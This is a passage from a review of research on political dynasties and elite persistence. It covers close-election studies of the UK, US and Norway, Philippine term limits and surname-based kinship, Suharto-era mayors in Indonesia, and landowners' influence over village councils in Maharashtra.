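where $v_i$ is the MP's vote, $v_j$ the vote of the nearest rival on the other side of the line between winning and losing, and $V$ the total.

Across all contested first re-election races from 1837 to 1910, MPs who served at least two terms were 7.8 percentage points more likely to have a relative follow them. In the 563 races within 5 points, narrow winners and narrow losers had about the same chance, with an estimated difference of −0.1 percentage points and a standard error of 3.1. This pattern is what one would expect if the raw association came from family traits rather than time in office.

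Van Coppenolle suggests that established families already controlled access to seats, so newcomers had little to pass on. MPs from families with several earlier members were far more likely to be followed by another relative, whether they won or lost their own close race. Relatives of cabinet ministers were also much more likely than other MPs to reach the cabinet, so power may have passed down through appointments rather than elections. Neither pattern is causal evidence, because the same family traits could produce both.

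The British and American results may differ less than they first appear to. For races within 5 points, the gap between winners and losers is 3.8 points in Congress (standard error 1.5) and −0.1 in the Commons. The British confidence interval extends about 6 points in either direction, so it includes the American estimate. The difference between the two countries is 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so chance could account for it. The British study is strong evidence against an effect as large as the Philippine one, but weak evidence against one as large as the American one.

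Norway, where voters choose between party lists, provides another null result. Fiva and Smith (2018), in *Political Dynasties and the Incumbency Advantage in Party-Centered Environments*, found that narrowly elected candidates gained an advantage in their own later races, but found no evidence that this helped their relatives. If relatives benefit mostly from a familiar name, the benefit should be smaller where parties decide who gets on the list.

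### Are narrow winners and losers alike?

All of these studies depend on the continuity assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because it concerns outcomes that never happened, but researchers can look for signs that it fails. In a placebo test, they treat a characteristic fixed before the election as if it were an outcome. Winning can't change a candidate's past, so a jump in that characteristic at zero means that winners and losers already differed. In a density test, they look for an unusually large number of cases just above the cutoff. Dal Bó and colleagues compared winners and losers on 12 characteristics, including age, education and occupation. In each of their two narrow windows, one of the 12 differed by more than chance would usually produce, which is about what we would expect if winners and losers were alike.

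The political scientists Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon raised the best-known doubt in 2011, using races for the US House since the 1940s. In *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*, Eggers, Fowler and colleagues examined races from 1946 to 2010 that were decided by less than half a point. A Democrat had won the previous election for the seat in almost 60% of the 59 races that Democrats won, and in 25% of the 54 that they lost. If the closest races were coin flips, the two percentages should be about the same. Some researchers suspected fraud or better lawyers in recounts, while Caughey and Sekhon pointed to well-organised campaigns that know how close a race is and make an extra effort.

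Eggers and colleagues then ran the same check on more than 40,000 close races, including House races in other periods, other American elections, and elections in nine other countries. They found no other case in which the incumbent party had an edge. They also showed that the House winners' other advantages, such as money and experience, disappear after accounting for which party held the seat. They think the postwar House may be a chance anomaly, since anyone who looks at enough sets of elections will find one.

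This pattern is only a limited threat to the study of Congress by Dal Bó and colleagues. Their narrow races took place around 1886 on average, long before the period in question. All of their candidates were sitting members, so if incumbents could tip close counts, they would have won clearly more than half of these races, but they won 267 and lost 253. Justin Grimmer and colleagues report a more relevant finding, which Eggers and colleagues also discuss. In House races since 1880, particularly in the earlier decades, candidates from the party that controlled state offices won more than their share of close contests. A party machine that could win a close race for a member might later find a seat for the member's son, which would produce the same jump at a zero vote margin even if time in office had no effect.

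Sonnet (2020), in *Essays on Dynastic Politics and Political Participation*, used records of early-career candidates from four countries to test whether winners of close races were more likely than losers to have had a relative in office before them. On average, winners were about 6 percentage points more likely to have had one. The figures below give this gap in percentage points for three versions of the test, and an asterisk marks gaps significant at the 5% level.

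| Country | All races | Margins under 10 points | Margins under 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.4 | 12.2* | 15.4* |
| Pakistan | 7.6 | 15.7* | 23.6* |
| Philippines | 8.8 | −9.8 | −16.9 |
| United States | 3.6 | 14.3* | 18.4* |
| All four | 4.1* | 8.7* | 12.6* |

The estimates vary a good deal around the average. The Philippine estimates are never significant and turn negative in narrow races, so the test gives no particular reason to doubt Querubin's comparison, but it is too imprecise to confirm it. For the United States, Sonnet found the imbalance in the records that Dal Bó and colleagues had collected. Their main estimate excluded members with earlier relatives, so the imbalance can't produce their result directly. When they put those members back in and controlled for earlier relatives, the effect was 5.7 points instead of 6.2. The imbalance could still point to an indirect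 problem. If something helps members of established families win tight races, a milder version of it, such as wealth or local standing, may help families that are about to become established.

Sonnet doubts that fraud explains the gap. He thinks it more likely that too few races are close enough for the winner to be effectively random, so researchers have to include less close races, which better-connected candidates win more often. If so, the gap should shrink as the margin narrows, but in three of the four countries it grows. The estimates also become noisier at narrower margins, so neither explanation is secure. Sonnet calculates that an imbalance of this size could noticeably reduce the main estimate in 9% to 40% of the close-election papers in leading journals, if family ties affect the outcomes in those papers as strongly as they affect who wins.

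### Heirs against outsiders

Other researchers have used close races to study what political families do with power. George (2019), in *Like Father, Like Son?*, studied Indian state and national elections since 2003 in which the top two candidates were a descendant of a former officeholder and someone from outside any political family. After a term under a narrowly elected descendant, villagers were less likely to live in a brick house or own a refrigerator, a phone or a vehicle. *Entrenched Political Dynasties and Development Under Competitive Clientelism* (2021) reports a similar result for Punjab, Pakistan, where local development was worse under entrenched families than under politicians from outside them.

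Marshall (2022), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, proves that this design generally can't show that belonging to a dynasty makes politicians govern badly, even when the continuity assumption holds. Suppose a famous surname wins a candidate 8 points of the vote, and competence wins votes too. An heir who only ties with an outsider must be weaker on other traits that together win 8 points, and competence may well be one of them. If the village does worse under the heir, researchers can't tell whether the family or the incompetence was responsible. Marshall calls the traits that keep such races close "compensating differentials". To rule them out, a researcher has to assume that the surname wins no votes or that the other traits make no difference to the village. Marshall reviewed 126 published studies that use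 this design, and only 8 acknowledged the problem.

Dal Bó and colleagues avoid this objection because they compare winning with losing among the same sort of candidate. The Indian and Pakistani studies compare one sort of winner with another, so the objection applies fully to them, and George provides evidence that the compensation is real. Descendants who were in a close race even though their party was having a good year, and who must therefore have been weak candidates, performed particularly badly in office. Those whose party was having a bad year did less badly. George used these swings to estimate that an average descendant, who wins by about 10 points, would perform much better than those in close races, but still worse than an outsider. *Seeing Like a District*, an article that builds on Marshall's, argues that close races can't separate one trait of a politician from the others.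 They can still show what happens to a district when an heir narrowly beats an outsider, whatever the reason.

George's most direct evidence of inherited power comes from redrawn constituency boundaries rather than close races. Redrawing changes how much a descendant's seat overlaps with the father's old one. For each 10% increase in the overlap, the same descendant won 1.2 points more of the vote and completed 2.8 points fewer of the local development projects. Differences in competence between politicians can't explain this, because George compares each descendant's results at different levels of overlap. Voters who had backed the father went on to back the child, who then had less need to work for their support.

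## Term limits and ruling families in the Philippines

Querubin found that holding office in the Philippines helps a politician's relatives win office later, so a law that cuts careers short ought to weaken ruling families. From 1946 until Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law and closed Congress in 1972, congressmen and provincial governors could seek re-election without limit. The 1987 constitution, adopted after Marcos fell, limited them to three consecutive three-year terms. It also prohibited political dynasties "as may be defined by law", which left the definition to Congress. More than half of the country's congressmen and governors had a relative who had held elected office before them, and 23 years later Congress still hadn't passed a definition.

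The term limits took effect but left gaps. A barred politician could immediately run for a different office, or run for the old one after sitting out a term, and his wife or son could run in the meantime. Querubin (2013), in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, tested whether the limits removed families from power or only individuals. He collected the names and votes of 6,920 candidates in 3,104 races for Congress and governor between 1946 and 2007, copying the older results by hand from the election commission's tallies.

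### Safer incumbents

Incumbents in their first two terms, whom the limits did not yet touch, became harder to beat.

| | 1946–1972 | After 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| First-term congressmen who won a second term | 45.8% | 63.3% |
| First-term congressmen who also won a third | 23.8% | 48.4% |
| First-term governors who won a second term | 34.2% | 59.0% |
| Average winning margin in congressional races with an incumbent | 16 points | 37 points |

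Querubin thinks strong challengers stopped taking on incumbents because they knew the seat would soon be open. Candidates from political families, who tend to be the strongest, made up 18% of the field for open congressional seats before 1972 and 26% after 1987. In races against a sitting congressman, their share of the challengers stayed at 15%. Before martial law every congressional race had at least two candidates, but after 1987, 63 races had only one, almost always the incumbent.

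The average number of terms a congressman served rose from 1.7 to 1.9, even though the limits barred a fourth term, which 14% of congressmen used to win. Terms were a year shorter, so the average time served probably fell a little. These are also before-and-after comparisons, and in the same period television reached more voters and congressmen gained discretionary funds to spend in their districts.

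### From the politician to the family

Term limits first forced congressmen out of office in 1998. Relatives took over 36 of the 83 vacated seats (43%). They included wives, children, brothers and cousins, many new to politics.

In the island province of Camiguin, Pedro Romualdo reached his term limit as congressman in 1998 and won the governorship instead. His son Jurdin won the vacant seat in Congress by more than 20 points. In 2007 both men reached their limits and swapped offices, so the family kept both even though each had a new holder.

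The Zubiri family of Bukidnon held one seat in Congress when term limits first took effect there, and by 2007 it held that seat, the governorship and a seat in the Senate. Dulay and Go argue in *When running for office runs in the family* that such arrangements affect policy, because a relative holds an office that could have gone to a rival who might have opposed the incumbent's choices.

Cases like these don't show what the limits did overall, because some of the families would have stayed in power without the limits. Barred politicians have won three elections in a row and are stronger than average, so Querubin compares them with politicians in their second term, who have also won repeatedly but can still run. His difference-in-differences estimate is the gap between the two groups' chances of remaining in power after the next election, minus the same gap before martial law, when neither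 group faced a limit, adjusted for place and year. The result depends on what counts as remaining in power, so the table gives the effect of the limits under each of several definitions he tried, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A top office here means a seat in either house of Congress or a governorship.

| What counts as remaining in power | Congressmen | Governors |
|---|---|---|
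| The incumbent keeps the same office | −56 (9) | −64 (19) |
| The incumbent holds any top office | −47 (9) | −23 (20) |
| The incumbent or a relative holds the same office | −25 (9) | −36 (21) |
| The incumbent or a relative holds any top office | −15 (9) | −5 (20) |
| The incumbent or a relative ever holds a top office again | +1 (6) | −5 (9) |

The first row shows only that the government enforced the law. Counting relatives cuts the effect roughly in half. Counting both relatives and other offices leaves no effect significant at the 5% level. Governors gain more than congressmen from changing offices because most provinces contain several congressional districts. A term-limited governor can choose the most promising one, while several term-limited congressmen may have to compete for a single governorship.

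Political families also kept their hold on elected office. After a third-term congressman left, the chance that someone from a political family held the seat went up, if anything, by an estimated 18 percentage points (standard error 10), partly because members of other established families won some of the vacant seats.

This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which predicts that an elite will offset a reform, although Querubin measures who holds office and not what the families spent to keep it. He argues that term limits do not change what makes a family powerful in its province, such as land, jobs, access to state money and sometimes violence.

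### How firm is the null result?

For congressional families, the estimate is −15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −33 to about +3. For governors' families, the interval is so wide, from −43 to +34, that the estimate is almost uninformative.

The raw counts suggest that congressional families lost some power under term limits. Querubin's figures imply that in the four elections from 1998 to 2007, relatives won 87 of the 218 seats left by congressmen who were barred from running again. If we also count the congressmen who became governors or senators themselves, the family kept a top office in about half of the cases. By comparison, 77% of second-term congressmen, who could still run, won again. The 27-point gap is hard to dismiss, although the comparison is crude because it makes no allowance for differences between the two groups.

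One of Querubin's own checks supports the same conclusion. Third-term congressmen had served twelve years before martial law but only nine after 1987, so Querubin also tried second-term congressmen, who had served eight years, as the earlier comparison. The estimated effect on congressional families was then −34 points with a standard error of 6, which is clearly significant, while the effect for governors stayed near zero. Querubin gives this check less weight because it adds first-term politicians to the comparison group, and they may differ from the others in many ways. This objection is reasonable, but it means the result for Congress depends on which comparison one prefers.

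Two biases make the term limits look more effective than they were, so correcting for them would strengthen Querubin's conclusion. If challengers were avoiding races against incumbents, weaker politicians were reaching their third term, and many of them would have lost the next election even without the limits. His data also leave out mayors and vice-governors, so a congressman who became mayor of a large city counts as having left power.

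The long-run estimate, in the last row of the table, supports his conclusion most strongly because it is close to zero and fairly precise. It is also a generous test of whether a family kept power, since one term by a cousin years later counts as much as unbroken control. Overall, the evidence suggests that the limits probably pushed some congressional families out of office at the next election but did little to keep them out for good.

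### What a surname proves

All of this depends on knowing which politicians are related. Nobody keeps a register of political families, so Querubin inferred kinship from names. A Filipino man or single woman carries the mother's maiden name followed by the father's family name, while a married woman carries her father's name followed by her husband's. The full name of the former president Benigno Cojuangco Aquino therefore shows that a Cojuangco married an Aquino. Querubin treats two politicians as relatives if they share any of these names and come from the same province. Using both names lets him find wives and some grandchildren whom a search by last name alone would miss.

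Shared surnames are a more reliable sign of kinship in the Philippines than in countries where many unrelated people are called Smith or García, because of a colonial decree. In 1849 the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, complained that Filipinos chose saints' names as they pleased and did not pass them on to their children, which made it hard to collect taxes or prevent marriages between relatives. He ordered a catalogue of about 61,000 surnames. Each town received its own portion, and local officials were supposed to give every family a different name. *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) explains that there may be Aquinos in several towns, but in principle each town should have only one Aquino family.

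Surname matching sometimes counts unrelated people as relatives. A check against politicians' biographies found that about 5% of candidates for provincial office who shared a name were not related. At that rate, about two of the 36 apparent relatives who took over seats in 1998 would be unrelated to their predecessors. These errors matter only when a new person wins the seat, which happens more often under term limits, so they make families look slightly more durable after the reform than they were.

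The decree also did not ensure that unrelated families had different surnames. Families that could prove they had used a surname for four generations could keep it (Lucero, 2024, *Pre-Claveria surname usage in Cebu*), and two such families in one town could have the same name. Philstar's *Ten things to know about the Catalogo* (2023) lists the belief that a shared surname proves kinship as a common misconception about the catalogue, since two unrelated ancestors may have taken the same name from the same page.

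Cruikshank (2021), *Franciscan Responses to Claveria's Decree on Apellidos*, found surprisingly little direct evidence of how fully officials applied the decree. The best evidence is an 1851 roster from the parish of Tigaon that lists people's old and new names together. In Majayjay, the priest asked the government to suspend the scheme. He had 14,000 parishioners, many of them in 61 scattered hamlets, and said that a man living there today might be in Manila tomorrow. The biographical check therefore matters more than the decree, because it tests whether surnames identify relatives among modern politicians, however unevenly officials assigned them.

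Tracking surnames also misses some kinds of continued control. If a governor barred by term limits installs an aide who takes instructions from the governor, the records show the family losing power.

Family names can also help researchers explain why politicians' relatives win. Cruz, Labonne and Querubin, in *Politician Family Networks and Electoral Outcomes*, used the two family names of 20 million people in about 15,000 villages to map which families had married into which. Mayoral candidates' families were on average better connected than 87% of the families in their municipality. The same candidate also won more votes in villages where the family had more marriage ties, with about 12 extra ties adding 1.3 percentage points. The ties made no difference in uncontested races, so a familiar name alone probably doesn't explain the votes. Cruz and her co-authors think that voters get jobs,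 money and services from politicians through chains of relatives and friends. A politician's wife or son can use much the same connections, which term limits don't remove.

### Wives, sons and the mayor's office

Term limits also applied to mayors, and they appeared to open the office to women. Women were mayors of 9% of Philippine municipalities in 1988 and 21% in 2010, with a jump from 10% to 16% in 1998, when the limits first barred anyone from running again. Labonne and colleagues compared changes in municipalities where the mayor had to leave with changes in those where the mayor could run again. When the mayor was barred, a woman was 17 percentage points more likely to run and about 11 points more likely to win. This effect accounts for more than two-thirds of the 1998 jump.

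The gain came entirely from the barred mayors' relatives. The chance that a female relative won rose by 16 percentage points, while the estimated effect for women from outside political families was zero. Most of the new women mayors held a seat that their family already had, so the number of women in office was a misleading measure of whether the reform was working.

Age is part of the explanation, because term limits force politicians out earlier than retirement or death would, often before they have a son old enough to run. Jejomar Binay, the mayor of Makati, reached his limit in 1998, when his only son was 20, a year too young to run. His wife Elenita served one term, then he returned for three, and his son took over in 2010.

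Filipinos use the word "benchwarmer" for a politician's relative who holds the seat for one term and then hands it back. Labonne and colleagues found 114 benchwarmers, 80 of them women. Among those who replaced a relative barred by term limits, 31% of the women and 10% of the men stepped aside for him after one term.

To test whether these women governed or their husbands did, Labonne and colleagues used municipal budgets from 2000 to 2009 to compare towns where a female relative succeeded a term-limited male mayor with towns where a male relative did. A survey in two provinces had found that women wanted more spending on health and education than men did. Yet the share of the budget going to these two areas, about 11%, changed by the same amount whether a woman or a man took over. The estimated difference was 0.00 percentage points with a standard error of 0.31, so a difference of one point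 would probably have shown up.

We would expect this if the family set the budget regardless of who signed it, but other explanations also fit. Transfers from the central government supplied about 82% of municipal revenue, and a mayor with little local revenue to allocate may not be able to change much. The wives may also have agreed with their husbands. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need cases in which the wife wanted something different and had the money to pay for it.

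### Inherited status is not governing power

The Philippine evidence at least concerns people in office. Other studies use family names to track wealth and social standing, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence about who rules. The political economist Soto-Tamayo makes a related point about nepotism, which involves both a family tie and the misuse of that tie. Most studies measure only one of these. A shared surname establishes the tie but not whether anyone misused it.

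Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched people in Florence's 1427 tax records with people who had the same surnames in the city in 2011. They call the modern group pseudo-descendants because nobody traced the family trees. The elasticity of earnings was about 0.04, which means that if one family earned twice as much as another in 1427, people with its surname earned about 3% more in 2011. Wealth persisted more strongly, as did certain occupations. A person was more likely to be a lawyer, banker, doctor, pharmacist or goldsmith if people with the same surname had often held that occupation in 1427.

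Florence had no equivalent of Clavería's catalogue, so some of these matches link unrelated people. Families that died out or moved away are also missing from the data. Barone and Mocetti allowed for both problems and the results held. But even a perfect family tree would show only that some advantages lasted for nearly 600 years. The tax records don't show whether the descendants of rich families had more say than anyone else in how the city was run.

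The two are more clearly separate in China. The Communist Revolution of the 1950s and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 aimed to abolish inherited advantage. In *Persistence through Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) found from archival records, census data and household surveys that the revolutions leveled incomes and schooling in the short run. But almost half a century later, the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earned 16% more than other people and had over 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues attribute this to knowledge, skills and values that families passed on, and to kinship networks that survived.

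These families recovered much of their economic standing under the Communist Party, which had set out to take it from them. The party still governs China, so their income isn't evidence that the old elite regained control of the state. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to examine who holds party and government posts and whose interests those officials' decisions serve.

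## Suharto's mayors after the fall of his regime in Indonesia

The Philippine evidence depends on how similar the barred and unbarred politicians were. Indonesia allows a cleaner comparison because Suharto's mayors left office in different years, for reasons that had little to do with them or their districts.

Suharto ruled Indonesia from the mid-1960s until May 1998, when protests during the Asian financial crisis forced him out. His vice-president, B. J. Habibie, took over and held free elections in June 1999, but his government let the district mayors appointed under Suharto finish their five-year terms. Each district's newly elected legislature chose a successor only after the mayor's term ended. Few documents explain the decision to keep the mayors, but Habibie was close to the Suharto-era elite, and the first elected president may have been too weak to reverse it.

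The mayors had real power. A district has about 500,000 people on average, and from 2001 district governments ran most health and education services, largely with central government money that they could spend as they chose.

### Terms that ended in different years

Mayors' terms ended in different years in different districts. Since the colonial period, the government had appointed a new mayor whenever the previous term expired, so a district's schedule shifted each time a mayor died or left early. A district whose last Suharto appointee took office in 1994 was due for a new mayor in 1999, about a year after the regime fell, while one whose appointee took office in 1997 had to wait until 2002. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Transitions to democracy and economic growth in Indonesia* (2023), a summary of a related study, reports that 18% of the handovers took place in 1999, 55% between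 2000 and 2002, and 27% in 2003.

Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann (2017), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture*, used these dates to measure what extra years under an old-regime mayor did to a district. Their main regression is

$$Y = a + b\,A + \text{controls} + e,$$

where $Y$ is an outcome such as the Golkar vote, $A$ is the year in which the last Suharto mayor took office, and $b$ is the effect of one more year. The controls include the island group and the votes in 1992 for Golkar, Suharto's party, and for its main rival. They used the year of appointment, not the year of departure, because a district in crisis might have pushed its mayor out early.

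Extra years should matter if influence takes time to build. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, every unit of influence costs the same, so an elite would buy the same total whether it had one year or two. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues assume instead that each additional unit bought in the same year costs more than the last. Suppose the first unit is worth 30 to the elite and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The first unit bought in a year costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on. An elite with one year would then buy 15 units, while one with two years would buy 10 in each, or 20 in total.

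### Was the timing close to random?

The comparison is fair only if the appointment year is unrelated to anything else that affected how a district was later governed. In the *Supplement to “The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture”*, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues (2017) tested whether 30 district traits measured in 1994 or earlier predicted the appointment year. The traits included Golkar's share of the vote in five elections from 1971 to 1992, violent conflict, population, schools, doctors and local revenue. Golkar averaged about 70% of the vote under Suharto, but its share varied widely between districts. That share did not predict the appointment year, whichever of the five elections was used.

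Only one of the 30 traits varied with the timing of appointments, and chance alone would produce one or two. Traditional birth attendants were more common in districts with later appointments, which is a slight problem because the study's index of health services counts their absence as a sign of good care. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues also followed the same villages from 1986 to 2011, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between districts, and still found that services worsened more where the old mayor had stayed longer.

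Mayors appointed in different years from 1994 to 1997 were also similar. They had about the same schooling, and all but two of those whose occupations the researchers could trace came from the military or the bureaucracy. The evidence on their ages and birthplaces is thin, since it covers fewer than half of them. There is also little sign that the government changed its appointments because it expected to collapse. In July 1997, ten months before Suharto resigned, *The Economist* still described the regime as fairly secure.

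The main sample has 129 of Indonesia's 295 districts outside Jakarta. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues left out districts that later split, because a new district got a new mayor early. They also left out districts whose mayors took office in 1998, because Habibie's government had appointed most of those mayors.

### A decade later

They measured every outcome after 2003, when all of these mayors' Suharto-era terms had ended. The table shows the effect of one extra year and the gap between districts with 1997 and 1994 appointees. Effects are in percentage points unless otherwise noted, with standard errors in brackets.

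| Outcome | Average | Effect of one extra year | 1997 appointees compared with 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that paid illegal fees to soldiers or police | 14% | +2.4 (0.9) | +7.6 (2.9) |
| Education services, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 (0.02) | −0.13 (0.06) |
| Health services, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.06 (0.02) | −0.07 (0.08) |
| Mayor or deputy with ties to the old regime | 71% | +10.9 (4.4) | +28.7 (13.9) |
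| Mayor whose coalition included Golkar | 21% | +13.1 (4.8) | +37.6 (16.9) |
| Golkar vote in 2004 | 21.6% | +1.6 (0.7) | +4.6 (2.2) |
| Golkar vote in 2009 | 15.2% | +1.4 (0.7) | +4.5 (2.2) |
| Number of candidates for mayor | 3.9 | −0.3 (0.1) | −1.4 (0.5) |

Martinez-Bravo and colleagues describe the fourth row as a 30% higher probability of a mayor connected to the old regime. The gap is 29 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 56 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The effects on schools and clinics are small. For education, the 1994 and 1997 groups differ by at most about an eighth of a standard deviation. But the researchers also found that districts with longer exposure had somewhat higher death rates among young children and mothers, and lower scores in the national junior high school exam.

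The extortion result fits what scholars of Indonesia have reported about how local elites survived. Army units were stationed in every district and no longer answered to an authoritarian government in Jakarta. Elites let these units run illegal businesses and charge firms for protection in return for help at election time. In the city of Medan, groups close to the military abducted opposition legislators to make them vote for Golkar's preferred candidate for mayor. Small firms whose owners did not know the mayor reported as large an increase in extortion as other firms. But the data do not show that any of the money reached the mayor's allies.

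### Did voters still punish bad mayors?

If an elite can buy or frighten voters, a mayor who neglects schools and clinics should be able to win again. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues classified districts as poor performers if their health and education services fell below a cutoff, then tested whether poor performance hurt the incumbent's chance of re-election less where Suharto's mayor had stayed in office longer.

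In the second round of direct elections, from 2011 to 2014, the link between poor services and re-election varied with the year Suharto's mayor was appointed. If poor services means the bottom 40% of districts, incumbents with poor services were 71 percentage points less likely to be re-elected in districts with 1994 appointees, 41 points less likely with 1995 appointees and 10 points less likely with 1996 appointees. In districts with 1997 appointees, they were 20 points more likely to be re-elected.

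This is the weakest part of the study. The second round covers only 46 districts, and the estimated effects are too large to take literally. With the cutoff at 30%, poor performers in the most exposed districts are estimated to be 62 percentage points more likely to win. In the first round, with 115 districts, the estimates have the same sign at all four cutoffs the researchers tried, but only one is significant, at the 10% level. Longer exposure also seems to have caused poor services, so poor performers in the different groups of districts may not be comparable.

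### What extra years can't tell us

Because the mayors' terms ended at different times, the study can estimate the effect of extra years in office during a transition. Every district kept its Suharto mayor for some time after May 1998, so the study compares districts that kept him briefly with those that kept him longer. It can't show what would have happened if Habibie had dismissed all the mayors at once.

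The study also can't show who gives the orders now. Only about 12% of the Suharto mayors won another term, so in most districts somebody else was in charge by the time the researchers measured outcomes. They counted a mayor as connected to the regime if the mayor or deputy had been a soldier, bureaucrat or politician before 1998. After three decades of dictatorship, that describes a large share of the people with any experience of government, including some who disliked the regime. A former civil servant may or may not take instructions from the old network. To find out, a researcher would need a record of decisions like the one Dahl made in New Haven. The Golkar vote is better evidence that some of the regime's influence lasted, because it doesn't depend on anyone's career history, but a party can win votes without controlling what its mayors do.

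### Incompetence and other rival explanations

Martinez-Bravo and colleagues argue, reasonably, that only elite capture accounts for all of their findings together. The mayors who stayed longest may instead have been bad at their jobs, and four years of mismanagement may have done more damage than one. That could explain worse clinics and perhaps even more extortion, but it doesn't readily explain why Golkar gained votes in the same districts or why fewer people ran for mayor there. If the extra time had let the mayors build a good reputation, that would account for the votes but not for the clinics. The case against incompetence therefore rests on the electoral results.

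Those results are less secure than the rest. Only 13 districts had mayors appointed in 1997. Without them, the effect of an extra year on Golkar's vote falls from 1.6 to 1.0 points in 2004 and from 1.4 to 0.7 in 2009, and neither smaller estimate is significant. The effect on an index of political competition shrinks by about two thirds, from −0.20 to −0.07 standard deviations, though the supplement still describes it as large. The estimates for extortion and services hold up. The one for connected mayors does too, but only at the 10% level.

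The mayors appointed in 1998 stayed longest, mostly until 2003, so the theory predicts the strongest effects in their districts. The effects go in the same direction as for the 1997 group but are mostly smaller. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues suggest that Habibie's government chose more capable or more moderate people, and these mayors were older and somewhat better educated. If so, the quality of the mayor matters as well as the length of stay.

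*Democratization, leader education and growth* (Pelzl and Poelhekke, 2023) used the same handovers to study competence more directly, tracking factories with at least 20 workers from 2000 to 2004. Employment fell by 5% after the handover where the first elected mayor had no college degree, and did not change where the mayor had one. Mayors without degrees raised local taxes on factories by about twice as much, and businesses in their districts reported worse infrastructure. The date of the handover is close to random but the new mayor's education is not, so some other feature of these districts could explain the results. However, employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the handover.

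Incompetent successors could explain the Suharto mayors' legacy only if districts with later handovers chose less educated mayors, and Pelzl and Poelhekke's figures show little sign of that. All the new mayors who took over in 1999 had degrees, but there were only five of them. The share with degrees was 78% in 2000, 82% in 2001, 86% in 2002 and 72% in 2003.

Data on central transfers don't support another possible explanation, that the central government gave these districts less money because it opposed their mayors. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues found no such pattern, even in the small grants that the government could award at its discretion. They also found no consistent link between the appointment year and later violence, which weakens the idea that soldiers extorted more only because some districts were out of control.

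Delay is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A district that kept its Suharto mayor until 2002 had also spent less time under elected mayors, and may just have been behind. Abeberese, Barnwal and colleagues (2023), in *Democracy and Firm Productivity*, used the same staggered handovers and found that democratization made firms more productive, so a late start alone could have held a district back. Pelzl and Poelhekke, who calculated productivity differently, found no average effect.

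If delay explained the whole difference, districts should look alike the same number of years after the handover. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues compared the 2004 Golkar vote in districts that changed mayors in 1999 with the 2009 vote in districts that changed in 2003, adjusting for the party's national decline. The gap remained close to its original size, although only 34 districts qualified. The effect on extortion also held in a similar comparison. For services, the estimates stayed negative but were no longer significant, so delay plausibly explains part of that result.

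Researchers can use the same design wherever a reform lets officials finish terms that end at different times. In *The Effect of Elections on Economic Growth*, Moricz and Sjöholm applied it to Indonesia's next reform, the direct election of mayors, which also reached districts in different years. In Chile, the mayors appointed by Augusto Pinochet's regime stayed on after he left the presidency, but every municipality held its election in 1992, so there were no late districts to compare with early ones.

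### Firms close to Suharto

The old regime also had ties to business. Hallward-Driemeier, Kochanova and Rijkers (2021), in *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, followed 246 manufacturing firms connected to Suharto, which had received favours such as import licences and cheap credit. In 1996, before the Asian financial crisis, they made up 1.1% of manufacturing firms and produced 15.8% of the sector's output. Suharto's relatives owned or managed 86 of them, which produced 3.8% of the sector's output.

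The wider group still produced 13.4% of output in 2000. To find out how much the firms' position had depended on Suharto, Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues compared changes in the firms' market shares with changes at unconnected firms. They left out 1997 to 1999 because of the crisis. Before 1997, a family firm's share of its industry was about 2.8 percentage points larger than that of an otherwise similar firm. After Suharto fell, this advantage shrank by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The median loss was much smaller, at 0.4 points, and 32 of 83 family firms gained market share.

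The drop suggests that political favours had supported part of the connected firms' size, as investors had evidently believed when the firms' share prices reacted to Suharto's illnesses. The size they kept is harder to interpret, because they still had factories, capital and know-how, which could keep a company large without further help from the state. Some businesspeople also went into politics or backed candidates for local office. Competition improved slightly more in industries where Suharto's family had held more market share, by about a tenth of a standard deviation for every 10 percentage points.

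Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues then used the mayors' staggered terms to test whether Suharto mayors who stayed on had protected connected firms. For the wider group, each extra year the mayor stayed reduced the loss of market share by 0.8 points, significant only at the 10% level. For family firms, the reduction was 0.3 points and not significant. The protection also didn't grow steadily the longer the mayor stayed, as it should have if the mayors were responsible. Only 34 family firms were in districts with usable dates, and only five of those firms were in districts with 1997 appointees, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

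## Landowners and elected village councils in Maharashtra

Landowners have no terms of office, so researchers can't date the start and end of their power as they could with the formal power of Suharto's mayors. Instead, researchers can compare places that have the same rules and elections but where different people own the main economic resource. If policy differs between those places, the formal rules can't explain the difference.

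Anderson, Francois and Kotwal made this comparison in Maharashtra, a large state in western India, in *Clientelism in Indian Villages* (2015). They concluded that landowners control many elected village councils through clientelism, giving people personal favours such as a loan or help during an illness in return for political support.

### The same council in every village

In 2007 the researchers surveyed 9,132 households in 320 randomly chosen farming villages across three regions. Each village had between 1,500 and 2,500 people, and 42% of sampled households were below the state poverty line. A village of that size usually has its own elected council, the gram panchayat. According to *Political Quotas and Governance* (Anderson and Francois, 2020), Maharashtra introduced secret ballots and universal suffrage for these councils in 1958. A 1992 constitutional amendment gave them more money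 and authority. Only the head of the council, the pradhan, receives a salary.

Councils bring government anti-poverty programmes to the village and draw up the lists of people who qualify. Of 15 major programmes that should have been available everywhere, the average village had about five. The most important for labourers was the state's Employment Guarantee Scheme, which promised any rural adult manual work at the minimum wage. Funds from outside the village paid for it, but the council had to propose a project and get it approved. The scheme operated in only 20% of the villages, although poor people had enough votes to elect a council that wanted it.

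In New Haven, critics could ask which of the thousands of measures that nobody proposed should count as non-decisions. In Maharashtra, the government had already drawn up a list of programmes, so the researchers could see which ones each village lacked, but they still had to find out why.

### Where Marathas own the land

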